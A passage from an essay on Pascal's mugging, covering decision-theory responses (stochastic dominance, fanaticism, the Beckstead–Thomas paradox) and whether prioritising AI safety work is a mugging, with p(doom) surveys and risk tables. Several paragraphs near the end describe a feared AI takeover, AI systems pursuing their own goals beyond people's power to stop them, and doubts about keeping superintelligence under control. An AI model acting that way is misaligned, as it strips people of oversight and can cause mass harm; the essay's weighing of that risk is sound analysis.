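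This rule looks too permissive. Suppose Pascal can toss a fair coin and win 2 Utils on heads or lose 1 on tails. Taking the bet doesn't dominate refusing it, because refusing guarantees that he loses nothing. Tarsney's main result is that taking the bet does dominate once Pascal is uncertain enough about how much value he will have regardless of whether he bets.

For any level of total value, winning lifts Pascal to that level if he would otherwise have been up to 2 Utils below it, while losing drops him below it if he would otherwise have been at that level or less than 1 Util above. Winning and losing are equally likely, but the range where winning helps is twice as wide as the range where losing hurts. If his uncertainty is spread widely enough and tails off slowly enough, the bet raises his chance of reaching every level, so he must take it.

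The mugger's offer is different because paying can lift Pascal to a given level only if the mugger delivers, and the chance of that is 10^−16 however much he promises. If the mugger doesn't deliver, paying drops Pascal below that level whenever he would have been less than 1 Util above it. So paying can dominate only if no range 1 Util wide contains more than about 10^−16 of the probability. If Pascal cares only about his own happy days and is sure that he has fewer than 30,000 left, some one-day range must contain at least 1/30,000 of the probability, so he may refuse.

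Someone who cares about the total value in the universe has far more to be uncertain about, such as how many planets have life. Wilkinson reads Tarsney's argument as requiring such a person to take many bets with a one in a billion chance of success, and probably some with much lower chances. He adds that even a small credence in very wide distributions makes the overall uncertainty wide enough to require bets that look fanatical. The rule therefore protects a selfish Pascal better than it protects a philanthropist. It also gives less guidance to people who know what they already have, since they are free to turn down even the coin toss.

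### Accepting the trade

*Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, defends choosing options that will predictably lose. The philosopher Wilkinson defends a view he calls Fanaticism, which is weaker than the full expected-value rule. Fanaticism is the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that having it with that probability is better than having the modest good for certain.

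Wilkinson's example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly save a life by distributing bednets against malaria. The other studies whether an exotic form of matter could run computations in the far future, and has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would choose the bednets, but Wilkinson distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. That shows how easily people neglect small risks, but Monton's argument doesn't depend on neglecting them, since he multiplies the payoffs by their probabilities and still rejects the result.

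Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns a donor who rejects Fanaticism and thinks some long shot no better than a safe option. The donor cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and is very unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age. Tarsney's mathematics shows that, with the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option, so the donor must choose it. But if the donor spent years on archaeology and found out exactly how good those lives were, they would go back to thinking the long shot no better, whatever the answer. It seems irrational to need the excavation when the donor already knows how it would affect the decision.

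The donor could avoid this problem by letting the comparison depend on how much value the past contained, as it does under a ceiling on utility. But then whether to fund bednets today might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which Wilkinson also finds absurd.

Fanatics face a similar problem. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two separate St. Petersburg games, each with a prize measured in utility. Whatever finite prize an expected-utility maximiser won in the first game, they would swap it for a chance to play the second. Yet the two games are equally good before either starts. So fanatics also know what they would prefer after learning more, but can't adopt that preference now. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Wilkinson's argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, and finds considerations on both sides.

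Even if Wilkinson is right about fanaticism, Bostrom's Pascal can refuse to pay. Wilkinson is writing about moral value, and he grants that having only one short life seems a good reason to refuse such gambles when only one's own interests are at stake. Fanaticism is also a claim about prizes that grow while the probability stays fixed. Someone who thinks that larger promises are proportionately less likely to come true can accept fanaticism and still refuse the mugger's offer.

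In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Russell (2022) asks whether Pascal should plan for his own mistakes. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that muggers are now looking for people like him, but Pascal is delighted because he expects to profit from every one of them.

Arnauld then supposes that half the muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half a 10^−20 chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10^−17. If he guesses the higher figure, a mugger who wants to make the deal look worth 1.5 Utils will offer 1.5 × 10^16 days. That offer is worth about 0.75 Utils, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500 Utils. Pascal should therefore plan to turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay the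 ones who seem less so.

Arnauld's more general point is that errors in small probabilities tend to inflate expected values. If Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, his guesses for a true probability of 10^−15 will average more than 10^−15, because the high guesses add more than the low ones take away. Correcting for such errors can protect him from muggers who offer relatively little. But the correction is always finite, so a large enough offer will still persuade him.

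### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas show why all of these views are hard to accept. A person on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent, so the expected number of years grows by a factor of 9.99.

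Each of these trades looks good on its own, but after 693 of them the chance of getting anything is below a half, and after 36,823 it is down to 10^−16, the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers a probability of about 1.9 × 10^−22 of getting 10^50,000 years. The person has given up a sure year of happy life and will almost certainly die that night.

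Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure good and any probability above zero, a chance of some larger finite good at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's Fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, even a tiny drop in probability outweighs any possible increase in the prize.
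- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's trades. If a view isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive figure. If each ticket is better than the last and the ranking is transitive, the final ticket must be better than the first, so the view is reckless.

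Pascal, with his million-Util ceiling, is timid. He would make seven trades and refuse the eighth, leaving him with a 99.3 per cent chance of ten million years. A discounter is timid too, but with Monton's threshold would make about 35,000 trades and almost certainly die. Tarsney's rule also permits timidity. Stochastic dominance is transitive, so if the rule required every trade, it would also require swapping the first ticket for the last, which it doesn't. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows, doesn't prevent recklessness unless utility has a limit, because a large enough prize can still make up for the reduced weight on winning.

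Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But if the devil then offered to swap the last ticket for the first, they would accept and could start again. If they would also pay a little for each improvement, he could take their money on every round. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take the option more seriously.

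Recklessness has its own problems once infinite rewards are possible. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite reward to any sure finite good, so they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite reward, which brings back Pascal's original wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but spend nearly everything looking for it instead of building a utopia. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, doubts that the chances of infinite value will cancel out exactly, and concludes that fanatics would have to keep searching for small imbalances between them.

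Timid people may not be safe either if they have doubts about timidity. Suppose Pascal thinks his utility is probably bounded but gives some credence to a theory on which it isn't. If he handles this doubt by maximising expected utility, and never prefers an option that all his theories rank lower, his overall utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If any function with positive weight is unbounded, so is the sum, and the mugger can name a number large enough to get the wallet. Pascal could avoid this by acting only on the theory he finds most probable, as some philosophers recommend.

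## Whether giving priority to AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that reducing existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future, should come before almost any other way of helping humanity, because so many people could live in the future. His reasoning closely resembles the mugger's in his 2009 dialogue. He lists machine intelligence as a likely source of such risk. People who worry about it often compare their p(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Critics say that the case for giving priority to AI risk rests entirely on the enormous stakes, and that anyone who gives money or a career to the cause has fallen for a mugging.

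### Ten quadrillion lives and a pint

Bostrom's first calculation covers only life on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there are 10^18 years of human life to come, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 10^−8, saves 10^8 lives in expectation, or, as Bostrom says, a hundred times a million lives.

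The second calculation also counts minds that run on computers across the reachable universe. Together they could live at least 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gives this figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and supposes that someone lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20. He values this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. But 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 is 10^30, so his value is too low by a factor of ten billion. Even an error this large doesn't change his conclusion, which is part of what bothers the critics.

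A reduction of 10^−20 is also 10,000 times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his word. If a charity asked for money because it might reduce the risk by that much, the critics would have a good case. But Bostrom doesn't think the risk itself is tiny. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. His calculations show how little a project would have to achieve to be worth funding, and a real project might achieve far more.

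Balfour turned the first sum into a mugging. In a pub, a stranger tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on, so Pascal must buy him a pint. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that buying the pint will save humanity. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, or 10^−15. With 10^16 lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

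Pascal objects that he is 99 per cent sure humanity will die out later anyway, so the pint is worth only a tenth of a life. The mugger takes a life to be about 20,000 days and says the pint is still worth 200 of them (a tenth of 20,000 is actually 2,000), and Pascal buys the drink.

He could have made the objection stronger. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it would survive four more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that makes about four billion future lives instead of ten quadrillion, and the pint would be worth about two hours. A high p(doom) therefore counts against an enormous future unless the risk falls sharply after the next century or so, and people who want to use both numbers need a reason to expect that fall.

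Balfour's mugger claims no magical powers and takes his figure of 10^16 from published research, so Pascal can't easily dismiss the size of the stakes. The weak part of the story is the link between a pint of beer and human survival.

### How likely the disaster is

Defenders of AI safety work usually reply that disaster is likely enough to worry about without any astronomical numbers. According to AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, the usual argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability, because it holds that disaster is plausible and perhaps even probable. A critic with good reason to think the odds are long should present that reason. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, also answers no in his video *Is AI Safety a Pascal's Mugging?* The introduction to *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an interview by Liron Shapira,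 gives Miles's p(doom) as between 10 and 90 per cent.

The author of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but the stakes made up for it. The author's own guess is about 1 per cent, and the essay points out that people reason about such chances all the time. If a library gives away ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which day, nobody accuses you of Pascalian reasoning for dropping in to check.

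In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the lowest was 5 per cent. Most attendees had already decided that the risk deserved their time, so the survey is poor evidence of what experts in general think. In an earlier forecasting tournament with a wider range of participants, experts and professional-standard forecasters gave probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. A few gave exactly zero, but even the 5th-percentile answer is billions of times higher than the odds Pascal gives the mugger.

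Some of the recent warnings come from people who know the technology well. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the start of a lecture he gave in Toronto in November 2026, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be about as able to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A few days later, speaking for himself and not the board, he said that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had already called a 10 per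 cent risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Christiano's estimate could be badly wrong, but it would have to be a quadrillion times too high for a takeover to be as unlikely as the mugger's promise. A takeover would not necessarily mean extinction, however. Yudkowsky has said he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now use it for any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low.

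### Small chances that people already act on

Even a likely disaster may be one that nobody can do much about, so Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, estimated how much a few more researchers could achieve. He imagined someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30 per cent chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. Five suitable people who spent their careers on the problem might raise the chance of solving it by a hundredth of that 30 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 10 per cent chance of superintelligence gives the team a 0.03 per cent chance of making the difference, or 0.006 per cent for each member.

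A chance of 0.006 per cent is about 1 in 17,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, each researcher saves 480,000 of them in expectation. Wiblin's argument therefore doesn't depend on the trillions of people who might live in the future, although counting them would add to the total. His assumptions are dated, since he estimated that five people would increase the existing effort by a fifth. If a hundred times as many people now shared the same total effect, each one's chance of preventing the catastrophe would be about 1 in 1.7 million, which is still far higher than Pascal's 10^−16.

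Groups of people can have much better odds. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a comment on figures from a talk, multiplies those figures to estimate the chance that current safety work is what prevents a catastrophe. They include a 40 per cent chance that humanity puts safeguards in place and a 30 per cent chance that current work is the reason. The product of all the figures is 7 per cent. The commenter doesn't necessarily accept this estimate, but remarks that people start internet companies with similar odds.

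People also spend money and effort guarding against much less likely disasters. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flying hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Airlines still make pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator, and nobody considers this a Pascal's mugging. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, though the chance of an impact is only about one in a million to one in ten million per century. These examples suggest one in a million as a cautious threshold, at or above which a low probability alone is no reason to refuse to act, but they don't settle what to do when the probability is one in 10^60.

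| Event | Probability | Compared with Pascal's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger keeps his promise to Pascal | 10^−16 | the same |
| A pint of beer saves humanity | 10^−15 | 10 times |
| A planet-killing asteroid hits in a given century | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 1 billion to 10 billion times |
| One extra researcher averts an AI catastrophe | 6 × 10^−5 | 600 billion times |
| Five extra researchers avert one | 3 × 10^−4 | 3 trillion times |
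| Current safety work averts one | 0.07 | 700 trillion times |
| AI takes over within a year | about 0.1 | 1 quadrillion times |

Someone might accept the figure for one extra researcher and still refuse to spend a career on it. Voting takes an hour and a pilot is paid for the day in the simulator, whereas a researcher may give up forty years of other useful work for a 1 in 17,000 chance. It is reasonable to worry about how much to stake on such a small chance, and people who are averse to risk will worry more, but the same concern would apply equally to a career spent trying to prevent nuclear war.

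### The probability of making a difference

The asteroid and takeover rows in the table give the chance of a disaster, while the others give the chance that somebody's action has the desired result. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that people on both sides have confused these two probabilities.

In his story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you complain that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 per cent.

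The reply clearly fails. If the stranger is honest, paying him raises the chance of heaven from a half to 1. The probability that he is honest is 1 in a bajillion, so paying raises the overall chance by only half of that. Across 10 bajillion people, that is still five souls saved in expectation, so Pascal would hand over his wallet. This case is a mugging for the same reason as the original, and it would still be one if the threat were an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth.

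So a high p(doom) doesn't answer the charge by itself. The size of p(doom) still matters, because it limits how much anyone can reduce the risk. If it were 10^−16, all safety work would have almost no chance of averting doom. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety makes Thornley's point that the risk may be large while a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

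Thornley thinks the influence is large enough. He says that the outcome is still uncertain and that his readers are at most about four steps from the presidents and company heads who will shape it. That doesn't establish much, because if each of the four steps had a 1 in 100 chance of passing the influence on, the chance of it getting through would be 1 in 100 million. That is far higher than one in a bajillion, but below the one in a million at which pilots and engineers take precautions. Wiblin's estimate supports Thornley's conclusion better than the four steps do.

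One response to Thornley is that safety work might also help to cause a catastrophe. Many people in the field think that some of their colleagues' respected projects have raised the risk. Thornley agrees that both chances count. If a researcher had a 6 in 100,000 chance of preventing disaster and a 5 in 100,000 chance of causing it, the net reduction in risk would be only 1 in 100,000, and slightly worse odds would make the career harmful on balance. Unlike the remote possibilities that Pascal tried to pair off in the alley, the disputes over whether safety work does harm are specific enough for people to investigate. One such dispute is over whether a safety technique also makes AI more capable.

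Another response is that many small efforts add up. Ten thousand researchers might together lower the risk by several percentage points, even if each contributes almost nothing. If they all dismissed the work as a mugging, they would lose a reduction in risk that they all wanted. This seems to me the most important difference from Bostrom's mugging. The mugger's victims can't improve their odds by joining forces, because if he is lying to one of them, he is lying to all of them. A researcher's chance of making the difference is small mainly because the task is large and many people share it. This contrast disappears, however, if the researchers' whole approach is mistaken, since a thousand people following it would then do no better than a thousand people paying the same liar. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even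 odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

People who cite a high p(doom) are also often talking about what a government should do, not giving career advice. They assume that if the danger is large, society could do a lot to reduce it. Thornley finds this plausible for the whole world or the US government, but much too doubtful to leave unstated when the question is what one person should do. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause in improving AI training methods would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, though he admits that few people share his view. This fits Thornley's distinction, since the staff of the two companies could together change the outcome even though one employee who favoured a pause might change nothing.

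### Where the numbers come from

Some sceptics would not be persuaded by any of these figures. When they call AI risk Pascalian, they mean that people are being asked to change their lives, or governments to pass laws, because of an argument with no track record. Pascal's wager likewise relied only on the admission that God might exist, without evidence that he did. If these sceptics are told that p(doom) is 10 per cent, they ask where the number came from, and a list of eminent people who agree with it doesn't satisfy them. They can add that a rule of paying anyone with a good enough story would direct money to the best storytellers.

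I think this is a better objection than the one about tiny probabilities, because the size of a probability matters less than what supports it. Suppose an election affects N people and one vote has about a 1 in N chance of deciding it. As N grows, the chance shrinks but the number of people who benefit grows to match, so voting is about as worthwhile in a country of a billion as in a town. If astronomers had good data showing that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of saving humanity, it would make sense to use that number in deciding whether to build it. Estimates of AI risk are much larger, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to base them on, as there is for engine failures.

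Poor evidence doesn't make a risk small, however. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that looks empty but may be home to a hungry lion. Someone who can't tell whether the lion is there isn't safe to enter. He also points out that a reassuring analysis can be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. The same reasoning should make people less confident in a p(doom) of 99 per cent.

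A sceptic could mark the estimates down, much as Karnofsky would. Dividing Wiblin's 0.006 per cent by 100 leaves a 6 in 10 million chance of making the difference. With eight billion lives at stake, each researcher would still save 4,800 lives in expectation. The sceptic may think even this too generous, or may prefer a charity with firmer evidence, but would then be comparing causes in the ordinary way. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds another reason for caution, the optimiser's curse, in which people who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to pick one that they have overestimated.

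More evidence has also appeared since Wiblin wrote. Christiano's Toronto lecture discussed the 2026 OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that recent events were "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". The hack can't show how likely a takeover is, but a sceptic can examine it, whereas Pascal had only the mugger's word.

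Evidence of danger doesn't show that a particular person can reduce it. The shakiest number in Wiblin's calculation is his estimate of how much five researchers would improve the odds, and there is no record of past successes to check it against. He thought it completely reasonable to call his figures far too optimistic, to question whether early work would help or harm, or to argue for waiting. He wanted critics to make those arguments with evidence instead of just saying "Pascal's mugging".
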